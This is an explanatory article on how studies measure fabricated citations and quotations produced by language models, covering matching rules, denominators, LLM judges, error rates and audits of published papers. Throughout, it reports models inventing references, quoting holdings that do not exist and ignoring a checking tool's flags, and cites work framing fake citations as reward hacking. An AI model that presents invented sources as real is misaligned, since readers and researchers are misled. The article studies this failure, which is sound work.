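# Measuring fabricated attributions in language models: metrics, judges and confidence intervals

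## What counts as a fabricated attribution, and how a rate is produced

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. They can name real books, court decisions and people this way, but they can also produce convincing references to sources that don't exist. Lawyers have filed such references in court, scientists have published them, and many studies since 2023 have tried to count them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 19.9% to 91.4%. Differences between models explain part of this range, but the studies also differ in what they count as an error, how they look for errors and what total they divide by.

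### Kinds of faulty attribution

An attribution is a statement that a claim, quotation or finding comes from a named source or person. One paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a journal, volume, page numbers and link. The journal volume contains no such article and the link was false, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari classified 100 such references that the detection company GPTZero had found in the conference's papers.

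An invented quotation also counts as a fabricated attribution. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* attributes to the journalist Kara Swisher a comparison of a language model to a mirror that is "ultimately empty behind the surface". Swisher replied that she "never said that", according to Futurism's *Book About AI's Effects on the "Future of Truth" Found to Contain*. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research and editing. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), he counts 26 quotations that did not hold up and says some of them were genuine quotations that AI tools altered during editing.

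In a third case, the source is real but does not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, describes a model that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model gave an efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited the identifier of an indexed medical paper. Jeong followed the link and found an ophthalmology study that does not mention a vaccine.

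Smith and Doe's article and Swisher's remark are fabricated attributions because the source, or the quoted wording, does not exist. The vaccine citation is an unsupported attribution, meaning that the source exists but does not contain what the writer credits to it. "Faulty attribution" covers both. A court filing reproduced in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) is close to the border between the two. It cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct reference, but quotes a holding that appears nowhere in the opinion. The attribution is fabricated because the quoted words do not exist, even though a search would find the case.

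The efficacy figure in the vaccine example was roughly right, but whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its attribution is sound. A false claim with no source attached is a factual error, not an attribution error.

Wrong bibliographic details cause more trouble. Among Ansari's 100 references is one to MuSR, a real paper on testing models' reasoning. The reference has the title right, but it omits two of the five authors, adds a stranger, and gives EMNLP 2023 as the venue where the paper appeared at ICLR 2024. GPTZero counted it as hallucinated. So would the rule in *CiteAudit* (2026), which requires some authoritative record to match every essential field. Zhao, Wang and colleagues look only for titles that do not exist, and would pass it. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, use a weighted score:

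score = 0.60 × title similarity + 0.20 × author overlap + 0.15 × year agreement + 0.05 × venue similarity

A reference is classified as existing if it scores at least 0.85, fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and unresolved if it scores in between. MuSR scores 0.60 for the title, 0.12 for three out of five authors, 0.075 for a year off by one, and almost nothing for the venue, so its total of about 0.80 leaves it unresolved.

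If the correct details in a flawed reference still lead a reader to one existing work, it is sensible to count the flaw as a bibliographic error rather than a fabricated attribution. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, treats incomplete references this way. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, forgives a wrong year or venue but counts a real title joined to another work's authors as fabricated, because the combination identifies no existing work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, classify a dead web address as stale if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds a copy from any date, and as hallucinated only if it holds none.

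The terms used in the literature do little to clarify what counts as a fabricated attribution. *GhostCite* (2026) uses "ghost citations" for both references that do not exist and references that do not support the claims they are cited for. Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, surveyed 64 human evaluations of "hallucination" and found that definitions were inconsistent and that five papers gave none.

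The choice of which errors to count changes the result even within a single document. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records ten fabricated authorities, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case in which New York lawyers filed a brief researched with ChatGPT. A count of non-existent cases alone would include ten of those eighteen errors. The gap is far wider for Jeong's biomedical agents. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations failed to resolve to a real paper, but of those that did resolve, an estimated 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper when one language model judged them, and 10.6% when a second model did. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) count non-existent and misnamed cases in *Who Checks the Citations?*, and so describe their rates as a lower bound.

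### From prompt to rate

Producing a published rate takes several steps, each of which can introduce its own errors. Researchers write prompts and a model answers them. Software then extracts the attributions, a search or a person checks each one, a rule turns the findings into verdicts, and someone adds up the verdicts.

The wording of a prompt affects how many attributions a model produces and how hard they are to get right. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), ten models that were not asked for references produced no recognizable citations in 3,030 answers. In *HalluHard* (2026), Fan, Delsad and colleagues require a citation for every factual assertion so that each can be checked. When Zhao, Tang and Qian restricted Claude Sonnet to a window of mostly recent publication years, the share of its citations that they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9%. A rate measured on one set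 of prompts may therefore not be representative of actual use, since users may ask for something else.

Models normally choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is one draw from many possible ones. Naboulsi and Zhao, Tang and Qian all set the randomness to zero, which removes most of this variation, and took one answer per question. Their results therefore describe models under a setting that few users encounter.

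Extraction software can miss an attribution or garble it. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports that GROBID, a widely used program for reading references out of PDF files, often drops entries when a list runs over several pages. Garbling is worse, because a garbled title matches no real paper and so looks invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a re-audit of AI survey papers, found that 78.5% of the references that had failed verification were real papers whose text the PDF extraction had corrupted, while only 5.1% were entirely invented.

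A database check, an automatic search for the cited work in bibliographic or legal indexes, can establish that a work exists, but it cannot quite establish that one doesn't, because indexes have gaps. Academic indexes do not cover US case law, for instance, so Naboulsi treats a court decision missing from CourtListener, a free archive of opinions, as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues initially could not match 4.9% of references in published papers. Removing non-academic sources and repairing titles reduced this to 1.54%, before a further search of Google Scholar. After that search, they counted as invented only the excess over the unmatched rate from the years before language models.

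A person or a program must interpret the search results and decide whether a real source supports the claim, which can't be determined from an index. Many studies use a judge, a language model that decides whether an attribution is faulty. Naboulsi had reason to use one, since the database check alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. Judges also make mistakes, both by flagging sound attributions and by missing faulty ones.

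**Aggregation.** Nothing is left to get wrong about the individual items at this point, but the same verdicts can still yield quite different rates.

### The denominator

Suppose a model receives 100 prompts. Sixty of its answers contain citations, 150 in total. Thirty of these citations, spread over 15 answers, are invented.

| Unit | Calculation | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | 30 of 150 | 20% |
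| Citing answer | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Prompt | 15 of 100 | 15% |

All of these rates are correct. The rate per citation suits a reader about to look up one reference, while the rate per prompt suits someone who wants to know how often a request produces an invented citation. A third option is to calculate the share of invented citations in each answer that has citations, then average those shares, so that every answer counts equally however many citations it contains. If each of the 15 bad answers contains four citations, two of them invented, this average is 12.5%. Zhao, Tang and Qian report a similar measure alongside their citation-level rates.

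The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of real systems. Rao and colleagues checked the web addresses in answers that several products had already given to a benchmark's 100 research queries. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, invented 3.5% of its web addresses, while GPT-4.1 invented 5.4%. But the agent gave about 41 addresses per query and GPT-4.1 about three, so the agent invented roughly 1.4 addresses per query and GPT-4.1 roughly 0.2. The number per query matters to anyone who has to check a whole report. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about legal drafting, where newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document and so leave more to verify even at a constant fabrication rate.

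### Refusals and unverifiable items

In the example, 40 answers cited nothing. Some may be refusals or admissions of ignorance, and others may be answers without references. A rate per citation leaves them out. A rate per prompt counts them as free of fabrication, which rewards a model for honest abstention but also for not doing what it was asked.

A second model might cite something in only 10 of 100 answers, with 20 citations in total, 8 of them invented and spread over 4 answers. It invents 40% of its citations, twice the first model's share, but its rate per prompt is 4%, against 15%, so it appears to fabricate less. This happens in practice with Naboulsi's measure, which is calculated per answer and scores an answer without citations as zero. The base version of OLMo-2, an open model, had not yet been trained to follow instructions and cited something in 5.3% of its answers, while the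 finished version did so in 76.3%. Only about 5% of the base model's answers could therefore have contained a fabrication, however poor its references were, and Naboulsi warns against interpreting its low rate as care. Reporting the share of answers that cite anything alongside the fabrication rate mostly solves the problem.

Items that nobody can verify are harder to classify. They can be counted as sound, counted as fabricated or left out of the calculation, and this choice may affect the rate more than any other. Naboulsi's database check sorted 40,840 citations into 21.7% real, 42.9% fabricated and 35.4% unverifiable. Counting the unverifiable ones as sound leaves the rate at 42.9%, dropping them raises it to 66%, and counting them as fabricated raises it to 78%. These rates use the raw labels, before the judge revised them. Naboulsi excluded answers that cited only unverifiable sources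 from the main analysis, then repeated the analysis with unverifiable citations counted as fabricated so that no answer was excluded.

A hand-checked sample is the best guide to how to treat unresolved references. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of their unresolved citations by hand and found 16 fabricated and 4 real, but could not resolve the other 15. Treating unresolved references as nearly correct would have been badly wrong in that case. In contrast, Rao and colleagues opened 600 web addresses of unknown status in a real browser and found that 89% were live or blocked only to automated visitors, so counting those addresses as fabricated would have been mostly wrong.

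### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge can pass a faulty attribution or flag a sound one. Researchers measure how often it makes each error with a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have graded. Suppose people have labelled all 150 citations from the example, and the judge's verdicts compare with theirs as follows.

| | Faulty, by human label | Sound, by human label | Total |
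|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 27 | 12 | 39 |
| Judge passes | 3 | 108 | 111 |
| Total | 30 | 120 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of faulty attributions that the judge flags, here 27 of 30, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound attributions that it passes, here 108 of 120, also 90%. Even so, its flags give a rate of 39 in 150, or 26%, when the true rate is 20%. Sound attributions are four times as common as faulty ones, so false alarms outnumber misses. The overestimate grows as faults become rarer. With only 3 faulty attributions in 150, the same judge would flag about 17 on average, giving a rate of nearly 12% when the true rate is 2%.

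Sensitivity and specificity can swap meanings between papers, depending on which class is treated as positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take "correct" as the positive class, so their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes. With faults as the positive class, that quantity is specificity. The human labels in the column headings may also be unreliable. Of the 64 evaluations that Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed, 27 reported no measure of agreement between annotators, and Naboulsi's labels come from a single person.

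Chance also adds uncertainty, which researchers usually express as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study. For 30 invented citations in 150, a standard formula gives about 14% to 27%. That formula treats each citation as independent, but citations in the same answer tend to be good or bad together, so the correct interval is probably wider. Even the wider interval leaves out the judge's mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends stating whether an interval reflects the choice of test items, the choice of calibration items, repeated runs of the judge, or some combination.

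## Experiments that ask models for references and look them up

The simplest way to measure fabrication is to ask a model for references and search for every one of them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder did this by hand for 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*. Software now does most of the searching, and four experiments in 2026 looked up roughly 600,000 references and web addresses in total. Their fabrication rates for individual models range from 3% to 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the software matches references to records and in the tasks the models were given.

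### From a reference to a verdict

The software first splits each reference into title, authors, year, venue and, if there is one, DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. Asking the model for a fixed format can make this easier. In *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues asked for JSON, a structured format that programs can read, but only 91% of the answers were well formed. They excluded the rest from the fabrication rate. Fewer than half of the answers from a small ByteDance model were readable, so its fabrication rate of 79% applies only to the readable ones. Zhao, Tang and Qian instead keep references that they cannot parse and label them unresolved.

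The next step is to find candidate records. Zhao, Tang and Qian look up the DOI in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, then search by title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, a free index, taking up to five candidates from each. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) similarly describes checking the DOI first, then the link that the model supplied, then searching the web for the title. A working DOI may belong to a different paper, so the software still has to compare the record with the reference. DOIs are also the least accurate field in model-written bibliography entries, according to a summary of one study in *MuninAI* (2026).

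Xu and colleagues search more widely. They try a local copy of DBLP (an index of computer science), then Google Scholar, then the open web. If these fail, a language model re-reads the raw reference in case the parser garbled it, and the search starts again. A wider search can only turn "not found" into "found", so it lowers the rate of references not found. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the free index OpenAlex supplied 548 real works from outside the biomedical literature.

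Citations to statutes can be checked without fuzzy matching. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal question answering, uses a collection of the laws to check whether the cited law has a section with the cited number. Naboulsi includes questions that have no correct citation, so any citation a model gives for them must be invented and no look-up is needed.

### One wrong title under four rules

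Scholarly references need fuzzy matching, and the choice of formula can determine whether a reference is judged real or fabricated. Sixteen papers at AI conferences cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift", by Hendrycks and others, from ICLR 2020. The paper exists, but its title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, returns the wrong title, which many authors may have copied.

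Xu and colleagues compare only titles, using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one title into the other. Here that means inserting "data processing" and deleting "under data shift", which is 33 characters including spaces. The longer title has 77 characters without punctuation, so the similarity is 1 − 33/77 = 0.57. Another common conversion gives 0.78. Both are below the paper's threshold of 0.9, so the reference counts as invalid.

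Zhao, Tang and Qian use a title measure that largely ignores extra words and changes of order, so the title scores about 0.92. This contributes 0.55 to their weighted score. A full author list adds 0.20 and the correct year 0.15, for a total of 0.90 before the venue is counted. That is above their threshold of 0.85, so the reference is classed as existing. If the reference named only Hendrycks, however, the author term could shrink enough to leave it unresolved.

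In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser divides the number of words two titles share by the number of distinct words across the two. The two AugMix titles share 10 of 13, or 0.77. Title similarity counts for 60 points, author overlap for 20 and year for 20, so the reference scores about 86 out of 100. Naser accepts 80 or more as confirmed and calls 65 to 79 a probable match. In *CiteAudit*, by contrast, Shi and colleagues fail an academic title if any content word is added, missing or reordered.

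| Rule | AugMix title similarity | Score that decides | Needed to pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 0.57 | 0.57 | above 0.9 | invalid |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | 0.92 | at least 0.90 | 0.85 | existing |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | 0.77 | 86 of 100 | 80 | confirmed |
| *CiteAudit* | not scored | exact words | all content words | fake |

A reader could still find the AugMix paper, so the reference to it, like the one to MuSR, contains a bibliographic error but is not fabricated.

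Xu and colleagues had grounds for choosing 0.9 as the threshold. Only 0.4% of references taken from real papers scored below it, compared with 50.3% of those that models generated. But the scores of the generated references rise gradually instead of falling into two clear groups, so any threshold will put near misses with similar scores on opposite sides.

### What each rule lets through

Ansari sorted the 100 fabricated references from NeurIPS 2025 papers by type. Sixty-six correspond to nothing real, like Smith and Doe's article on avatars. Twenty-seven mix real and invented details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four have a valid identifier that belongs to another work. One of these gives a preprint number that leads to a real paper with a different title and different authors. Two contain unfilled template text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname". Ansari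 classes the last as a "semantic" hallucination, a title that suits its field but belongs to no work.

The categories overlap considerably, and Ansari was the only coder. Most invented titles sound plausible, for instance, and Ansari gave 63 of the references "semantic" as a secondary label. The categories still help show what each kind of check would miss. A title search catches wholly invented references but passes a real title with invented authors. Testing only whether an identifier works would pass identifiers borrowed from other papers. Comparing every field catches nearly everything, but also flags mistakes that people have always made.

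Models may also have learned some fabricated references from existing papers. Ansari found one of the NeurIPS references, to a non-existent paper on depth estimation, in an early version of another paper, and suggests that a model learned it from there. This is probably uncommon, since the models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* rarely reproduced even parts of the fabrications already in circulation and generally made up new ones.

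Shi and colleagues built a benchmark to test the checkers themselves, with 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering real references: 1,000 have a wrong title, 1,000 a wrong author list, and 500 a wrong venue, year or identifier. The other 467 are errors they found in manuscripts and scholarly records. The "fake" references therefore include many whose source a reader could find.

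GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the constructed half of the benchmark, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the half drawn from actual manuscripts. Its specificity fell from 100% to 52%. At that rate, a checker would flag about 19 references in a sound bibliography of 40. GPTZero's false alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. Shi and colleagues argue that their constructed fakes are realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in each half. This doesn't show that the real references were comparable, and those in the constructed half were evidently much cleaner. Their own system, which uses a matching rule much like the one used to label the references, wrongly flagged about 4% and 5% of real references in the two halves.

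False alarms have also been a problem in practice. ICLR ran an automated reference checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant false-positive rate, according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a set of 2,526 test references for comparing such checkers.

### Half of 331,809 references

Xu and colleagues ran the largest of the experiments. They tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, on 40 fields of computer science. Each prompt named a field and a representative paper, required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, and ruled out apologies and empty lists. A model that could recall only four relevant papers therefore had to fabricate at least six references or break the instructions. The researchers expected 375,440 references, extracted 331,809 and found 50.3% of those invalid. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate of invalid references, 14%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B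 the highest, 95%. The rate was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Manual checks found few errors in the matching. All 400 sampled references classed as valid were real, and 392 of 400 classed as invalid were invalid. Xu and colleagues count a reference with a wrong title as invalid, though, so a reader might still have been able to trace some of the 392. They describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in ordinary use, which seems right given the prompt.

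They found that 28% of the references that models dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. The 2025 figure is partly unavoidable, since training data for these models ended before or during that year. Models also repeated real references far more often than invented ones when given the same prompt again. Naser found a similar pattern with different models. References that recurred in at least two of three runs had a match in the databases 89% of the time, compared with 29% for those that appeared only once. Asking twice is therefore a simple way to filter out many invented references, although it favors famous papers.

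### A cut-off that more than doubles the rate

Naser tested ten mostly mid-sized models on structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The prompts asked for at least eight papers but told the model to cite only those it was confident existed. Under the strict threshold, which required a score of at least 80 points, 42% of the 69,557 citations counted as hallucinated, with rates ranging from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the overall rate to 17% and Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 33.5% to 11.8%. It also moves Kimi K2.5 from sixth place to last.

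Naser had GPT-4.1-mini, with web search, re-check 225 citations, 75 from each band. It judged all of the confirmed ones real, along with 71 of the 75 probable matches and 8 of the 75 that had scored below 65. Applying those shares to the whole data set gives an overall rate of about 17%, so the lower threshold looks much more accurate than the one behind the headline figures. This evidence is fairly weak, because the re-check relied on another language model instead of people, and with a sample of 75, the true share of real citations in the lowest band could be anywhere between about 6% and 20%.

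A second difficulty is that Naser's totals by model combine references recalled from memory with papers picked from a supplied list. Some prompts listed real papers and told the model to pick five. The design implies about 600 such prompts per model, which would yield about 3,000 picks, and GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 citations in total. If it picked five papers each time, its leading position reflects choosing from a list more than recall. This mixture would also explain why the rates Naser reports for prompts asking for recent work (74%) and foundational work (55%) are both well above the overall 42%.

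The control condition has a similar flaw. Its prompts told the models not to cite papers, so the 3,030 answers without citations show only that the models followed this instruction. They don't establish Naser's conclusion that models fabricate only when asked to cite, because models might also fabricate citations when a prompt doesn't mention them.

### Keeping the doubtful references separate

Zhao, Tang and Qian were more cautious and counted separately the references that they could neither confirm nor reject. They put 144 questions from six broad fields to Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each question came in five versions: a plain request, one that set a range of publication years, one that asked for a survey of the literature, one that told the model not to claim access to training documents, and one that combined all these constraints.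 The models produced 17,443 citations without web search.

With the plain request, the software confirmed 38% of Claude Sonnet's references, classed 16% as fabricated and left 46% unresolved. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24%, 28% and 48%. Adding the year window reduced GPT-4o's confirmed share to 2%, even though its references looked right and almost always had dates within the window.

To test the labels, the researchers checked 100 citations by hand and agreed with the software on 75. Some agreement would occur by chance, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

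κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side used each label, they would agree on about 33 of the 100 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Most disagreements involved the "unresolved" label. People agreed with 31 of the 32 "existing" labels and 29 of the 33 "fabricated" ones, but with fewer than half of the "unresolved" ones. Redistributing the unresolved references in the proportions found by the hand check would raise Claude Sonnet's fabrication rate on the plain request from 16% to about 37%. The effect of the year window remains after this correction, but the absolute rates clearly depend on how the unresolved references are counted.

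### Invented links in spite of web search

Rao and colleagues tested ten commercial systems with web access, which could copy the address of any page they found. All ten still gave some addresses that had neither a working page nor a copy in the Wayback Machine. The share ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. For four OpenAI models, none of the dead links had ever been archived, which suggests that the models composed those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

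Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links at a higher rate than simpler search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. The difference comes almost entirely from Gemini, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

Rao and colleagues also call their rates lower bounds, which is only partly convincing. Counting pages that block automated visitors as live lowers the rate, but the archive has never captured many real pages, and if one of these is now dead, it counts as invented. The range also leaves out three systems whose links all appeared to be fabricated, because the researchers suspected that these systems had not really searched. More encouragingly, three models reduced the share of dead links in their answers to below 1% when they could call the checking software as a tool. GPT-5-nano,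 a smaller model, called the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

### Models of 2026

Newer models still invent many scholarly references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% without web search. Among the five models that came out in 2026, fabrications made up 35.3% of responses, and only 31.8% had every field right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it was one of only two models that ever declined to give a reference. It answered only about half the time, so roughly a fifth of the references it did give must have been fabricated.

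The best results come from law. In *NitiBench+*, published in November, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of Thai statutes from memory and invented none. Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2%, but the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. It is easier to avoid inventing statute sections than papers, because a long legal code has hundreds of numbered sections and a wrong number will usually match one that exists. Consistent with this, most of the invented citations were to invented laws. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero.

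Models also do very well when they only have to choose references from supplied records. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models built reference lists from such records, and at most 1.2% of any model's citations matched no record. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 0.09%. The contrast with its biomedical result suggests that the main weakness is recall, and that restricting a model to retrieved records can remove most fabrication.

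### Why these rates do not belong in one table

The results of these experiments can't be combined into a single ranking of models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick appear in both of the largest reference experiments. Xu and colleagues report 14% for DeepSeek and 46% for Llama. Naser reports 29% and 34% at the strict threshold, and 14% and 12% at the lower one. Llama's rate is therefore about three times DeepSeek's in Xu's experiment but slightly lower than DeepSeek's at Naser's lower threshold, so no single conversion factor would reconcile the results. The experiments' designs can still be compared in a table.

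| Experiment | Field | References requested | Doubtful items | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | computer science | exactly 10, 20 or 30 | count as invalid | on and off |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | four fields | at least 8, or 5 from a list | count as hallucinated | no |
| Zhao, Tang and Qian | six broad fields | 5 or 8 | separate class | no |
| Rao and colleagues | web research questions | no fixed number | blocked pages count as live | yes |

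Fabrication rates vary widely by field. In GhostCite, the average rate was 29% for computational linguistics and 80% for digital libraries, and DeepSeek's rate ranged from 3% to 53% across fields. Within a field, the rate also depends on how obscure the topic is. Naser cites an earlier study in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar disorders.

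The number of references requested seems to matter less than one would think. Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference between requests for 10, 20 and 30. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for eight references in a survey instead of five in a paragraph, Claude Sonnet did better and the two open models did worse, but the wording of the prompt changed along with the number. Whether the prompt allows a model to give fewer references than requested may matter more, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

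Web search is the hardest factor to compare. In GhostCite, turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning together barely changed the average rate and raised GPT-5's from 43% to 59%. But Xu and colleagues used an intermediary service's settings, which may not have activated the vendors' own search tools, so the result is weak evidence about products that do search. How doubtful items are counted can matter just as much. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 18% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated visits. Its share of dead links was 8.5% because those links were counted as live, and would have been 26.7% otherwise.

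### Existence is not support

A successful look-up shows only that a source exists. Jeong's biomedical agent cited a real ophthalmology study for the efficacy of a vaccine, and that reference would have passed a look-up. Zhao, Tang and Qian state that they did not check whether a confirmed reference supports the claim beside it, and the other three experiments did not test this either. None of the four tested relevance systematically, even though a model can lower its fabrication rate by naming the best-known works in a field whatever the question. Some results suggest that models tend to name well-known works. The papers that recurred most often in *GhostCite* were landmarks such as the one that introduced NeRF, a method for rendering 3D scenes. In Naser's data, the typical confirmed reference had between about 360 and 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while 50 to 100 is normal for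 those fields.

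## Audits of published papers and of products in use

Audits examine published reference lists or answers from products in use, whereas experiments examine the references models produce when researchers write the prompts. In 2026, two teams audited scientific papers on a very large scale. Both covered PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles, but one team found a per-reference fabrication rate there more than thirty times the other's.

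### Two counts of the same archive

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they searched 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000.

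In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 in arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a random 10% sample of PubMed Central. They estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 hallucinated references. This figure is approximate because the team projected the final months of the year from an exponential curve.

These totals cover different years and different repositories, so rates for PubMed Central in 2025 are a better comparison. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits and reports Zhao and colleagues' rate as 0.27% of references. Topaz and colleagues found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 458 papers from that year. Across their whole audit, affected papers averaged 1.44 fabricated references, and the team checked about 39 references per paper,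 so their 2025 rate works out at roughly 0.008% of references.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team was able to count. Topaz and colleagues kept only references with a PubMed identifier, the number of an article's record in the PubMed index, which excluded 23% of the total. Software fetched the record for each number and compared it with the title and other details in the reference. If a mismatch remained after a series of filters, the software searched for the reference's title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The reference counted as fabricated if the title was found in none of them, and as a reference error otherwise.

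An invented article has no PubMed record. A reference to one could enter the count only if it carried the number of some other, real article. Some do, and the same team's later *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* describes the flagged references in these terms. But many invented references presumably carry no number at all, and those were in the excluded 23%. (Badalova and Mayr describe the condition as a DOI or a PubMed identifier, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists the exclusion of references without a PubMed identifier among the audit's limitations.)

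The wrong PubMed identifiers may not have come from authors or their chatbots. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) points out that few journals ask authors for these identifiers, and suggests that publishers' or the archive's own matching software attached many of them. If so, the count partly reflects that software's matching errors.

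Zhao and colleagues needed only a title, so they could count invented references with no identifier, as well as references to conference papers and other work outside PubMed. The excluded 23% of references could account for the whole gap if about 1.1% of them were fabricated, some 140 times the rate among references with identifiers. A difference that large is plausible because real biomedical articles usually have a PubMed number and invented ones never have one of their own.

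| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central papers | 2,471,758 | 374,807 (a 10% sample) |
| Years | 2023 to February 2026 | 2020 to 2025 |
| A reference needs | a PubMed identifier | a title |
| Counted as fabricated | wrong identifier, and title not found | unmatched titles above the rate of November 2022 |
| Protection against false alarms | successive filters | baseline subtraction |
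| Rate per reference, 2025 | about 0.008% | 0.27% |

### False alarms when fabrications are rare

Both teams had to find fabrications among published references, nearly all of which are sound. Suppose a check wrongly flags one sound reference in 10,000 (a specificity of 99.99%). Among 97.1 million references, it would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications that Topaz and colleagues reported. Even if it also caught all of 4,000 real fabrications, only 29% of its flags would be correct.

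Publicly available checkers fall far short of that specificity. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents, 71 of which they had verified by hand. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of those 71. HalluCiteChecker had the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 problematic references, while RefChecker missed only one but wrongly flagged 36 sound ones. At HalluCiteChecker's false alarm rate, the Lancet team would have had to clear about 27 million wrongly flagged references. The test was small, and some of the errors came from reading PDFs, which isn't necessary with PubMed Central's structured records. Still, the false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands to reach the specificity the Lancet team needed.

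When a collection is small, people can check every flag. *Testing Our Foundations* audited computing-education papers and found 464 candidates, of which 30 were confirmed as hallucinated after checking by hand. Reporting all the candidates as findings would have inflated the count about fifteenfold. The audit's criteria were deliberately strict, so a few of the other 434 may also be fabricated. All 30 confirmed cases were in recent papers, and the number at SIGCSE TS, the field's main conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

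### Filtering again and again

Topaz and colleagues had 97.1 million references to check, so they put the flagged ones through successive filters. If a first check wrongly flags 1% of sound references, it leaves about 971,000 false flags. A second, independent check that clears 99% of those would leave about 9,700, and a third such check would leave about 97.

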